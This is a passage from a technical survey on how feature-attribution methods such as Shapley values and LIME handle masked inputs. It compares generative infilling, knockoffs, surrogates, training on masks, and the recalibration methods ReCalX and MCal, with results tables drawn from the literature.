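Recent tabular foundation models make a third estimator practical. TabPFN is a transformer pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a training table and new rows, and returns predictions for those rows without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* treats each kept set $S$ as a separate regression problem. The table holds only the columns in $S$, the targets are the outputs of the model to be explained, and TabPFN's prediction at $x_S$ estimates the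 conditional average. This method had the lowest error on three of the five real datasets tested. On the other two, it came close behind tree-based estimators, which had an advantage there because the explained models were also built from trees.

On abalone data with eight features, the best earlier method took about 12 hours and TabPFN took about 4 minutes, although on different hardware. But the number of sets of kept features still doubles with every added feature, and a table with 14 features took almost three days with TabPFN's default settings. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses TabPFN in a similar way to measure confounding in causal studies, where there is no single fitted model with inputs to mask.

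TabPFN also accepts missing values, so one can supply the complete table once and leave the masked cells of the new rows blank, but this worked badly. On three of the five datasets, version 2.5 had larger errors with blanks than independent replacement did (0.40 to 0.45 against 0.20 on diabetes data, for example), probably because the synthetic training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Most of the gap closed when the table that TabPFN received as context contained the same pattern of blanks. The same explanation fits XGBoost's skewed predictions on blank cells, described earlier. A model that accepts missing values can still handle them poorly if nothing in its training or context resembled the explainer's masks.

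### Infilling images

For images, an early method called Prediction Difference Analysis averaged the classifier's output over plausible contents of one patch given the rest of the picture. This requires a model of the conditional density, as Sarpong and Commey point out. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) instead used an inpainter, a generative network that fills holes in photographs. Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's prediction when the inpainter supplies the rest. It gives each pixel a dropout probability and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, which takes about a minute per image on one GPU and requires access to the classifier's gradients. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, maps made with the inpainter had a smaller share of important pixels outside the box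 around the object than maps made with mean colours, blur or noise. This result favours the inpainter only to the extent that the classifier relies on the object and not on its background.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainter to LIME and two other methods. They illustrate the problem they wanted to solve with a photograph of a freight car, for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.39, but greying out much of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Both drops were smaller when the inpainter filled these regions instead.

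They also tested how well each kind of replacement removes evidence by erasing the bird from 1,000 photographs and counting how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Content in place of the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting left less evidence than blur or grey did. Noise scored even lower, but a low score can also mean that the replacement disrupted the classifier. Some of the 8.9% may be legitimate, because a bird's habitat is evidence about its species.

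Inpainters are trained to fill holes in backgrounds. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and used the same inpainter to fill in the background, it produced unnatural scenes with feathers and beaks. This is a serious limitation for Shapley values, because half of their weight falls on kept sets with less than half of the features. Newer generators have similar problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to repaint the important part of a picture as the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most 50% of the image, because with larger holes Stable Diffusion often just adds another object. Stable Diffusion also performs poorly on scattered single pixels and on some of ImageNet's finer distinctions between classes.

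An inpainter can also restore the evidence that the mask was meant to remove. In the freight-car photograph, it filled in the hidden part of the car, so masking that part barely lowered the probability. Whether this is an error depends on what the scores are for. When half a freight car is visible, the other half is almost certainly there, so the hidden half is redundant under a correct conditional average. But leave-one-out scores then fall to almost zero for every patch that can be predicted from its surroundings, however much the classifier uses it. Shapley values are less affected because they also include cases in which both halves are masked.

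Filling the masked region with a single plausible completion can also make the classifier overconfident. Suppose the kept pixels belong to a husky in 60% of cases and to a wolf in 40%. The conditional average for "husky" is then about 0.6. An inpainter that always fills in the more likely animal produces a husky, and the classifier might return 0.99, which is badly overconfident even though the picture looks natural. Averaging over many varied completions would correct this, but it requires one classifier query per completion.

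### Knockoffs and manifold restriction

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, tried to stop infill from restoring evidence. They argued that important pixels get no credit if the infill is highly correlated with the original. They instead used knockoffs as infill, which Barber and Candès introduced in statistics in 2015 to select relevant variables. A knockoff $\tilde{x}$ is an artificial counterpart of an input $x$ that meets two conditions. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ unchanged, and $\tilde{x}$ carries no information about the label beyond what $x$ carries. The knockoff should also be as uncorrelated with the original as these conditions allow. Because of the swapping condition, a mixture of original and knockoff features looks like real data whichever original features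 one keeps.

Popescu and colleagues built knockoffs of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They blanked a pixel, passed the image through a variational autoencoder and used the decoded value as that pixel's knockoff. The knockoffs depend heavily on the generator. An overfitted generator produces near-copies of the original, and the larger of the two autoencoders they tried did overfit.

Knockoffs can also violate the principle that a masked prediction shouldn't depend on the masked values. The generator reads the entire original image, so each knockoff pixel can carry information about other pixels that the explainer later masks. This may be why many of the knockoffs turned out to be typical examples of the same digit.

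Manifold restriction, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, needs a second model, $m$, that estimates whether an input is realistic (1) or not (0). One draws the masked features from random rows and averages only over the realistic combinations:

$$f_S(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(x_S, X_{D \setminus S})\, m(x_S, X_{D \setminus S})\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl(m(x_S, X_{D \setminus S})\bigr)}.$$

The denominator is the share of draws that are realistic. It must be above zero for the method to work, but it can be tiny. If the features depend strongly on one another, nearly every draw is unrealistic and the average is taken over the few that remain. Photographs are an extreme case, since a splice of two random photographs hardly ever looks real. At the other extreme, if every combination of fever and cough sometimes occurs, the method discards no draws and reduces to independent replacement. Its masked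 predictions therefore need not match the label frequencies, even for an ideal classifier.

An alternative is to multiply each output by the density of the input, so that rare inputs count for less. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can give a score of zero to the only feature a model uses. For example, if two independent features have standard normal distributions and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, the product of the output and the density depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero.

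### Training on masked inputs

Training on masks changes the classifier instead of the input. Each training step takes a new labelled example $(x, y)$ and draws a new kept set $S$ at random, independently of $x$ and $y$. It replaces the features outside $S$ with a mask value that never occurs in real data, runs the classifier on the result, and adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy with the true label $y$.

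To find the ideal output, consider all examples that look the same after masking, with the same $S$ and the same kept values. The classifier has to return one list of probabilities $q$ for all of them. If $p$ is the list of label frequencies among them, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the classifier, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. The ideal output is therefore $P(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$, which is calibrated for every kept set. In the flu example above, 65% of patients with a fever had flu. With only the fever kept, conditional replacement returned 0.55, for an average loss of 0.668. An output of 0.65 gives the minimum loss, 0.647. So training on masked inputs can correct errors that conditional replacement inherits from the classifier.

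The argument holds only if the mask value shows which features are missing. If zero means both "masked" and a true zero, the classifier has to return one compromise prediction for two different situations. The masks must also be random, because if they depend on the label, their positions reveal it. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to retraining a classifier on inputs without the features that an explanation ranks highest.

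How often training uses each kept set doesn't affect the ideal output, but it matters a great deal for a real network with limited data. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023) explains a hospital risk score with Shapley values, using a model trained with each of 70 features masked half of the time. If features are masked independently, 99.7% of the masks keep between 23 and 47 features. Shapley values weight all sizes from 0 to 69 equally, so almost two thirds of their weight falls on sizes that training rarely covered. Drawing the number of kept features uniformly, as Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) do in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, avoids this.

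Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave a reason for such training that doesn't rest on calibration. They accept much of the case for explaining outputs as they are, and agree that when a given trained model's confidence falls after a word is masked, the masking caused the fall. But they object that the masked output may not reflect what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an explanation to show. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and then explains it by replacing the word with a special mask token. The token never appeared in that training, so the output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights, the random seed and the designer's settings. Every importance score includes this arbitrary output.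 Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Carter and colleagues' results support this argument, since two copies of ResNet18 that differed only in their random start performed very differently on the same heavily masked images.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every input to each training batch. The copy has the same label and keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points.

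Before this training, the method used to remove words mattered a lot. Using a mask token or blocking the attention mechanism worked best. Setting a word's internal representation to zero was up to 10.5 points worse. Averaging over replacement words from BERT was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which counts against plausible replacements for text. With an ideal classifier and an ideal source of replacements, averaging would give the most accurate prediction the remaining words allow, so at least one of the two must have been far from ideal. After training on masks, the differences between the other four methods almost disappeared.

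Training on masked inputs also made explanations score worse on common tests. One test, comprehensiveness, measures the drop in confidence after masking the words that an explanation marks as important. For explanations found by random search, this drop was up to 24 points smaller in the retrained models. Hase and colleagues attribute the original models' better scores to the strangeness of the masked inputs, which makes it easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1. If they are right, a model can appear harder to explain because it handles masks sensibly.

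They don't claim to have removed all influence of the random seed. Their masked copies also never keep more than half of the words, so the training doesn't cover lightly masked inputs. Leave-one-out relies entirely on such inputs, and Shapley values rely partly on them.

Covert and colleagues found a similar pattern with vision transformers, on everyday photographs, pet photographs and X-rays of bones and joints. They deleted patches at random and measured how far the predictions moved from those on the full image. Most ways of deleting patches worked well when less than a quarter of the image was missing. Beyond that, the predictions moved much further unless the model had been fine-tuned on masked images. After fine-tuning, dropping patches and setting them to zero gave similar results. The fine-tuning minimised the same divergence that the test measured, so the test favours it, but the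 text experiments also found that the choice of replacement matters much less once a model has trained on masks.

### Whether a retrained model or a surrogate is the right model

One objection to retraining is that the scores then explain a different classifier from the original. This objection holds only if the original stays in use. If the retrained version replaces it, the scores describe the model that makes the decisions, although the replacement requires a training run and may reduce accuracy.

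A surrogate leaves the original in place. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, and Covert and colleagues fit theirs by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(X) \,\|\, g(X_S)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

over random kept sets. The best possible $g$ is again the average output $\mathbb{E}(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S)$, as with the squared error that Frye and colleagues used. That average is a property of the original classifier and the data, so the surrogate is a tool for estimating it, much as a sample of random draws would be. Any error the surrogate makes enters the scores through the formula $A\varepsilon$.

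The surrogate doesn't capture the classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, because it learns only from the classifier's outputs on complete photographs. An explanation of ResNet-50 through a surrogate therefore wouldn't show ResNet-50's tendency to label blackened photographs as crossword puzzles. This suits a user who wants to know what the evidence in a picture contributes, but not an engineer who wants to find such errors. Like conditional replacement, a surrogate also gives credit to a feature that the classifier ignores if it copies one that the classifier uses. *FastSHAP* describes this as measuring a model's dependence on the information in a feature instead of its algebraic dependence on the feature.

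The objection is stronger against a separate model trained on the true labels. Its ideal output is $P(Y \mid X_S = x_S)$ whatever the original classifier does, so every classifier for the same task would get the same explanation. In the flu example, with only the fever kept, a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs would return 0.55 and one trained on labels 0.65. The second figure is medically more accurate but doesn't depend on the classifier. For a similar reason, Hase and colleagues object to judging explanations with a separately trained model, since the results may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the model that does the task.

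Taufiq and colleagues consider a surrogate even harder to train than the classifier, which is plausible because one network has to handle every kept set. On the drug survey, the error of Frye and colleagues' surrogate was very close to the lowest possible, but that survey has only ten yes-or-no features. For an image with 196 patches, nobody can compute the lowest possible error, so it is hard to tell how close a surrogate comes to it.

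Even a perfect surrogate doesn't make every use of the scores safe. *Don't be fooled* gives the example of a patient who has a 55% chance of returning to hospital and whose discharge note says "denies chest pain". A reader who sees only the words that support a return will miss "denies", and the chance may appear to be 80%. That could be a correct prediction for the words shown, but it misleads the reader because those words were selected to support a return.

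### Costs and access

| Approach | Access to the classifier | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replacement | Queries (FIDO also needs gradients) | A generator for each kind of data; many draws per masked prediction | Restores the evidence, or invents content when little is kept |
| Knockoffs | Queries (gradients when used with FIDO) | A generator for each kind of data | Stays too close to the original |
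| Manifold restriction | Queries | A detector of unrealistic inputs; many draws | Few draws pass the detector |
| TabPFN, one regression per kept set | Queries on ordinary inputs | Up to $2^d$ regressions | Becomes too slow with many features |
| Surrogate | Queries on ordinary inputs | One training run per classifier | Unknown errors on large inputs |
| Training the classifier on masks | Full control and labelled data | A training run; a small loss of accuracy | Explains the new model, not the old one |

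Drawing several completions for each masked input multiplies the number of classifier runs. Covert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP needs more than 100,000 masked predictions to converge on a vision transformer with 196 patches. With 50 completions for each, one explanation would take more than five million classifier runs, plus the generator's work. A surrogate needs one run per masked prediction, so when there are many inputs to explain, it soon saves more computation than its training took. *FastSHAP* reduces computation further by training another network to output the Shapley scores in a single pass. Covert and colleagues' version for vision transformers was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 120,000 masked predictions.

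Sridhar and colleagues object that replacement methods tend to suit one kind of data, and that models available only through an API can't be retrained. A surrogate partly avoids the second problem, because it needs only the model's output probabilities on ordinary inputs, if the API returns them. But a surrogate that could reproduce a large language model's predictions from any subset of the words might have to be nearly as capable as the model itself. All these methods require a lot of computation, which is one reason Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs instead, with MCal.

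## The case for recalibrating outputs on masked inputs

Recalibration corrects only the last step, in which logits become probabilities, without changing the masked input or the classifier. One fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on masked examples, then applies it to every masked prediction the explainer collects.

The idea grew out of work on ordinary calibration. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) proposed calibrating a classifier on unmasked inputs before explaining it. Löfström and colleagues (2023) studied the same link in *Investigating the Impact of Calibration on the Quality of Explanations*. Decker and colleagues credit these papers with the first empirical evidence that calibration may help explanations, but argue that calibrating on unmasked inputs is not enough. They found that a temperature fitted on clean data often made calibration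 under masking worse. Their method, ReCalX, fits its temperatures on masked inputs.

### ReCalX

Decker and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode, which comes down to four steps:

1. Divide the masking levels from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width.
2. For each bin, take every labelled validation example and mask it at random several times, each time at a level inside the bin.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the total cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs on these masked copies and the true labels.
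4. During an explanation, work out the masking level of each kept set and divide the logits by the temperature of its bin.

If an explainer keeps 35 of an image's 100 patches, for example, the masking level is 0.65, so ReCalX uses the seventh temperature.

Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples and ten masks per example at each masking level, which gives 2,000 masked copies per bin. Ten bins therefore take 20,000 classifier runs, a fraction of what a single Kernel SHAP explanation of a vision transformer can need. The 2,000 copies share only 200 labels, but each bin has just one parameter to fit. A few hundred examples gave most of the possible improvement, and using more than ten bins helped little. Looking up the temperature adds milliseconds to an explanation.

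In the earlier example with three features, the logits were four times too large when only one feature was kept, which moved feature 1 ahead of feature 2. If the same factor applied to all inputs at that masking level and the corrected predictions were calibrated, ReCalX would fit a temperature of 4 for that bin and 1 for the others. These separate temperatures would restore the corrected scores exactly, which a single temperature for all levels couldn't do.

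The expected loss for a kept set depends on the entropy of the labels, the information in the outputs and the calibration error. Dividing the logits by a temperature changes only the calibration error, as the next part explains. So if it lowers the average loss of a bin, it lowers the average calibration error of the bin's kept sets by the same amount.

But the average error can be small even when individual errors are large. In the earlier example, the kept sets with fever alone and cough alone fall in the same bin, and their errors cancel. The best temperature for that bin is 1, which leaves both errors unchanged.

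The table gives the calibration error on fresh examples. The second and third columns of figures are after ReCalX.

| Data and stand-in | Classifier | Maximum before | Average after | Maximum after | Cut in maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, mean | MLP | 0.153 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 89.4% |
| Covertype, mean | MLP | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 92.3% |
| Credit, mean | MLP | 0.476 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 88.8% |
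| Pol, mean | MLP | 0.674 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 75.1% |
| Electricity, mean | Residual network | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 58.5% |
| Covertype, mean | Residual network | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 91.7% |
| Credit, mean | Residual network | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 6.9% |
| Pol, mean | Residual network | 0.863 | 0.073 | 0.091 | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, zeros | ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 96.9% |
| ImageNet, zeros | DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 97.4% |
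| ImageNet, zeros | ViT | 0.262 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, zeros | SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 85.1% |
| ImageNet, blur | ResNet50 | 0.416 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 96.7% |
| ImageNet, blur | DenseNet121 | 0.071 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 87.1% |
| ImageNet, blur | ViT | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, blur | SigLIP | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 82.1% |

These improvements are large and look reproducible. In the earlier paper, Decker and colleagues reported maxima after ReCalX of 0.014 for DenseNet, 0.013 for ViT and 0.030 for SigLIP when masked features were replaced with zeros, close to the later figures.

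Adapting to the masking level accounts for only part of the gain for ResNet50 with zeros. An ordinary temperature fitted on clean images lowered the maximum from 0.418 to 0.181, and ReCalX lowered it further to 0.013. For the ViT, the ordinary temperature raised the maximum, so the adaptation accounts for the entire gain.

Recalibration worked less well for the residual network on the credit data. The average calibration error roughly halved, from 0.072 to 0.037, but the maximum hardly changed, so at least one masking level remained nearly as badly calibrated as before. The classifier's errors at that level may have been of a type that temperature scaling cannot correct.

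Decker and colleagues also applied recalibration to regression models that predict a whole distribution instead of a single number. These models have no logits to divide by a temperature, so recalibrating them requires other increasing functions. This reduced a quantile-based calibration error on two tabular datasets.

### Keeping the information in the outputs

A correction could make a classifier look good by replacing its outputs with something unrelated. To rule this out, Decker and colleagues require the correction $\mathcal{T}$ to be information-preserving:

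$$I\bigl(\mathcal{T}(f_S(X), S), Y\bigr) = I\bigl(f_S(X), Y\bigr) \quad \text{for every kept set } S.$$

The corrected output must have the same mutual information with the label as the original output. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, this mutual information equals the predictive power of the kept feature set, so all corrections that preserve it and calibrate perfectly lead to the same global scores.

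Temperature scaling satisfies the condition because one can undo it. In terms of probabilities, a temperature $T$ turns $p_k$ into

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Raising each $q_k$ to the power $T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers the original probabilities. With $T = 2$, for example, the correction turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and squaring and rescaling these recovers the original values. The correction therefore loses no information as long as the temperature is known.

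Decker and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a more general proposition, which covers any deterministic correction that is strictly increasing in each component. Temperature scaling meets this condition for logits, but not for probabilities when there are more than two classes, because each new probability then depends on all the old ones. For example, if two masked inputs have outputs (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.38, 0.61, 0.01), a temperature of 2 changes the first class's probabilities from 0.40 and 0.38 to 0.37 and 0.41, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling still preserves the information, by the direct argument.

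Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes within one prediction, but it can change which of two masked inputs gives a particular class the higher probability. Two features can therefore swap places in an attribution ranking even if their masked inputs have the same masking level and the same temperature.

Information preservation is a weak requirement by itself. A correction that swapped the probabilities of "flu" and "healthy" in every output would satisfy it. ReCalX also keeps the order of the classes, so it stays much closer to the original classifier than information preservation requires.

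### Errors that no temperature can correct

ReCalX keeps the order of the classes, so it doesn't correct a wrong top class. After recalibration, ResNet-50 would still label the same half-blackened photographs as crossword puzzles, only with different probabilities.

Suppose a classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.3 on a group of masked scans, 60% of which contain a tumour. The KL calibration error is 0.19. The logit for tumour over healthy is −0.85, and dividing it by a higher temperature moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it. At 0.5 the error is 0.02. A temperature can therefore remove about 90% of the calibration error while "healthy" remains the top class for every scan in the group.

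This example matters for the ImageNet results because ImageNet's thousand classes are about equally common, so a classifier that gave each class a probability of 0.001 would be almost perfectly calibrated. High temperatures bring predictions on heavily masked images close to this uniform distribution. That is the right correction if the classifier can do no better than guess on such images, but the low calibration errors alone don't show how much of the improvement came from flattening the outputs. Flattened outputs differ little from one another, so comparisons between heavily masked images add almost nothing to the attribution scores.

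Unlike dividing the logit, adding a constant to it can change the top class. In the tumour example, adding 1.25 raises the probability from 0.3 to the correct 0.6, so the top class changes. MCal allows this kind of correction.

### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues apply an affine map to the logits $z$ of a masked input:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

With $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ constants, one for each class. Guo and colleagues had used the same form, called matrix scaling, for ordinary calibration. MCal fits it to a different target, the frozen classifier's top class on the unmasked input $x$, so it needs no true labels. It runs the classifier on a masked copy of $x$ and adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy between the corrected output and that class.

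A single map can serve all masking levels, but Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate map for each. They fitted maps at sixteen levels for images, from 0 to 15/16, and at ten levels for text and tables. During an explanation, the map fitted at the nearest level is applied to the output for each masked input. On the three datasets for which they plot the comparison, separate maps left less bias than a single map.

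An example with artificial data in three classes illustrates the effect. Masking pulls the outputs for one class towards another, and accuracy is 59%. An affine correction raises it to 93%. The correction works because the masked outputs for each class still form a separate cluster, even though the clusters lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If masking had mixed the clusters, no affine map could have separated them.

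Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and the corrected logits are linear in $W$ and $b$, so the cross-entropy is a convex function of $W$ and $b$. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Sridhar and colleagues conclude from this that training is guaranteed to reach the same optimal solution every time, which doesn't quite follow because a convex function need not have a minimum.

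The clearest case is masking level 0, where the "masked" copy is the original input, so the target is always the class that already has the largest logit. Multiplying all logits by 10 lowers the loss, multiplying them by 100 lowers it further, and no finite factor minimizes it. A flu probability of 0.6 becomes 0.98 with a factor of 10 and approaches 1 as the factor grows. The fitted map therefore depends on when training stops, which in these experiments was after 5,000 steps. The same can happen at other levels whenever an affine map can reproduce all the clean predictions in the training set.

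This matters for explanations because every calculation uses the output on the full input. If the correction pushes that output towards 1, the scores add up to a larger total. A penalty on large entries of $W$ would prevent this. Using the full list of clean probabilities as the target, instead of the top class alone, would also prevent it, because the best map at level 0 would then leave the outputs unchanged.

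The constants in $b$ have a more reliable effect. At a minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each $b_k$ is zero, which means that

$$\text{average of } q_k \text{ over masked inputs} = \text{share of clean inputs with top class } k,$$

where $q_k$ is the corrected probability of class $k$. If the classifier predicts "tumour" for half of the full scans, then the corrected tumour probabilities on the masked scans average 0.5. With a separate map for each level, this holds at every level. Temperature scaling has no constants and so offers no such guarantee.

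### Missingness bias after MCal

The missingness bias counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities. These counts change in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise the bias directly. Sridhar and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy instead, but this can still leave some bias. In the earlier flu example with all features masked, the best MCal can do is return 0.3 for everyone, which gives the right average but leaves the bias at 0.36.

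Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with six alternatives on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for the first three, Llama-3.1-8B for the next two and XGBoost for the last three. "Replace" means masking features in a different way, using mean colours for images, deletion for words and column means for tables. "Retrain" means fine-tuning on inputs with each feature masked half the time. "Architecture" means built-in handling of missing features, such as attention masks. "Temperature" and "Platt" are standard calibration methods, and Platt gives each class its own factor and constant. The figures are missingness biases, and those for MCal are averages over masking levels.

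| Dataset | Uncorrected | Replace | Retrain | Architecture | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
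| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart rate) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven datasets. On the brain scans, retraining leaves about a tenth as much bias as MCal, but it barely helps the language model and slightly increases the bias on MedQA.

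The comparison with retraining is tilted in MCal's favour, because MCal gets a separate map for every masking level in the test, while the retrained classifier is a single model. That classifier was trained with each feature masked with probability ½. For an image with many patches, almost all such masks cover close to half of the image, but the test includes levels up to 15/16. When MCal used a single map for all levels, it usually left more bias than retraining did. MCal still takes far less compute than retraining, and users can also apply it to a retrained classifier.

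Small differences in the table may not mean much. On tabular datasets, the uncorrected classifier and the "Replace" baseline both use column means, so their biases should agree apart from random variation, but they differ by about 0.04 on two of the three datasets. MCal's advantage over the uncorrected classifiers is much larger than that, but its lead over retraining on the tabular datasets is never more than about 0.006.

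The missingness bias reported for temperature scaling on MedMCQA looks wrong. It is 0.781, compared with 0.189 without correction. The bias depends only on the top classes, which a positive temperature cannot change, so the two figures should match. They do match on all three tabular datasets, and they are within 0.005 of each other on four other datasets, where new random masks could explain the gap. Sridhar and colleagues don't comment on the MedMCQA figure. It may be a misprint, since 0.181 would fit the pattern. The optimiser may also have found a negative temperature, which reverses the order of the classes, or a temperature so high that rounding produced ties, which software often breaks in favour of the first answer. Whatever the cause, the figure is not evidence that a positive temperature increases the bias.

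By the same reasoning, ReCalX would leave every missingness bias in the table unchanged, since it too applies a positive temperature to each prediction. The Platt results are more surprising, because that method includes constants that could shift predictions away from an overrepresented class, yet it increased the bias on four datasets. If it was fitted on clean inputs, as Guo and colleagues did, its constants would not reflect the skew that masking causes.

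A classifier could assign the right number of scans to each class and still choose the wrong scans, so low missingness bias doesn't show that the corrected predictions are right. Measuring accuracy helps check this. On brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet, Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal raised accuracy or left it similar at all masking levels, with no significant loss on clean inputs. They add that MCal can sometimes lower accuracy, because it also learns from the classifier's wrong predictions.

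They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in how the network represents the input. The evidence supports this for their datasets. If the logits on masked inputs carried no information about the clean prediction, the best affine map would return nearly the same probabilities for every input, and accuracy could not recover. But the datasets have few classes, and nobody has shown that an affine map could repair a failure as complete as Inception v3's on randomly masked ImageNet pixels.

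### How the corrections enter the scores

A correction that depends on the masking level can give credit to a feature that the classifier ignores. Restoring such a feature leaves all logits unchanged but may move the input into a bin with a lower temperature. With a logit of 2, lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and the ignored feature gets credit for the increase of 0.15.

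A feature that has no effect on the corrected predictions still gets a Shapley score of zero, but a feature that has no effect on the original classifier may not. An auditor could therefore not treat a nonzero score as proof that a lender's model responds to an applicant's sex. The problem is small for an image with 100 patches, because restoring them one by one crosses only nine boundaries between bins. In a table with ten features, almost every restored feature crosses a boundary. MCal has the same problem when it uses a separate map for each level.

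For MCal, the constants and the matrix affect the scores differently. This is easiest to see when the explainer scores logits instead of probabilities. Let $\phi^{(k)}$ be the Shapley scores for the logit of class $k$. If one map serves all masking levels, the corrected scores are

$$\phi^{(k)}_{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\phi^{(j)},$$

and $b$ drops out. The corrected scores for "tumour" are then a mixture of the original scores for all the classes. If the constants differ between levels, they add the same amount to every feature's score, like any other term that depends only on the masking level. The part of MCal that most directly corrects the skew therefore cannot change the ranking of these scores.

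Recalibration can still make the scores more useful, because it changes which features score zero. If each black patch lowers the tumour logit by the same amount, even patches over empty background get positive scores, as in the earlier example. Adding that amount back to the logit for each masked patch brings the background scores to zero. When the explainer scores probabilities, the ranking can also change, since the same shift in a logit moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1.

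Neither method distinguishes a mask that covers the tumour from one of the same size that covers background, except through the logits. Two kept sets at the same level that produce the same logits get the same corrected prediction, even if one original prediction was too high and the other too low. Errors that vary between kept sets of the same size can distort rankings the most, and both methods correct them only partly.

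### Practical requirements and limits

| | ReCalX | MCal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | True labels | The classifier's top class on the clean input |
| Parameters per masking level, $m$ classes | 1 | $m^2 + m$ |
| Can change the top class | No | Yes |
| Data to fit it | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
| Measure tested | KL calibration error | Missingness bias |

Both methods need more than the name of the predicted class. The full list of probabilities is enough for temperature scaling, because log probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, which the softmax removes. One can also fit an affine map to the log probabilities. But some commercial language models return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, which Sridhar and colleagues list as a limitation of MCal.

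The number of classes is a serious constraint for MCal. Each map has 20 parameters with four classes and 1,001,000 with ImageNet's thousand. A language model that chooses from a large vocabulary would need far more. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and recommend regularisation. ReCalX has one parameter per level regardless of the number of classes, which is why 200 labelled images were enough for ImageNet even though most classes had no example among them.

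The correction has to be refitted when the masking scheme changes. The ViT is much worse calibrated when inputs are masked with zeros than with blur, so it is unlikely to need the same temperatures for both. Decker and colleagues found that errors under different kinds of masking can be strongly correlated, so a correction may partly transfer, but refitting takes so little compute that there is little reason to rely on that.

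The choice of kept sets also matters. Both methods learn from random masks, which suits Shapley sampling and LIME. An explainer that searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction produces very unusual masks. In Carter and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, classifiers stayed accurate on such masks but were no more accurate than chance on random ones. A temperature fitted to the random masks would make the classifier badly underconfident on the selected ones, even at the same masking level.

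## What a correct prediction on a masked input would be

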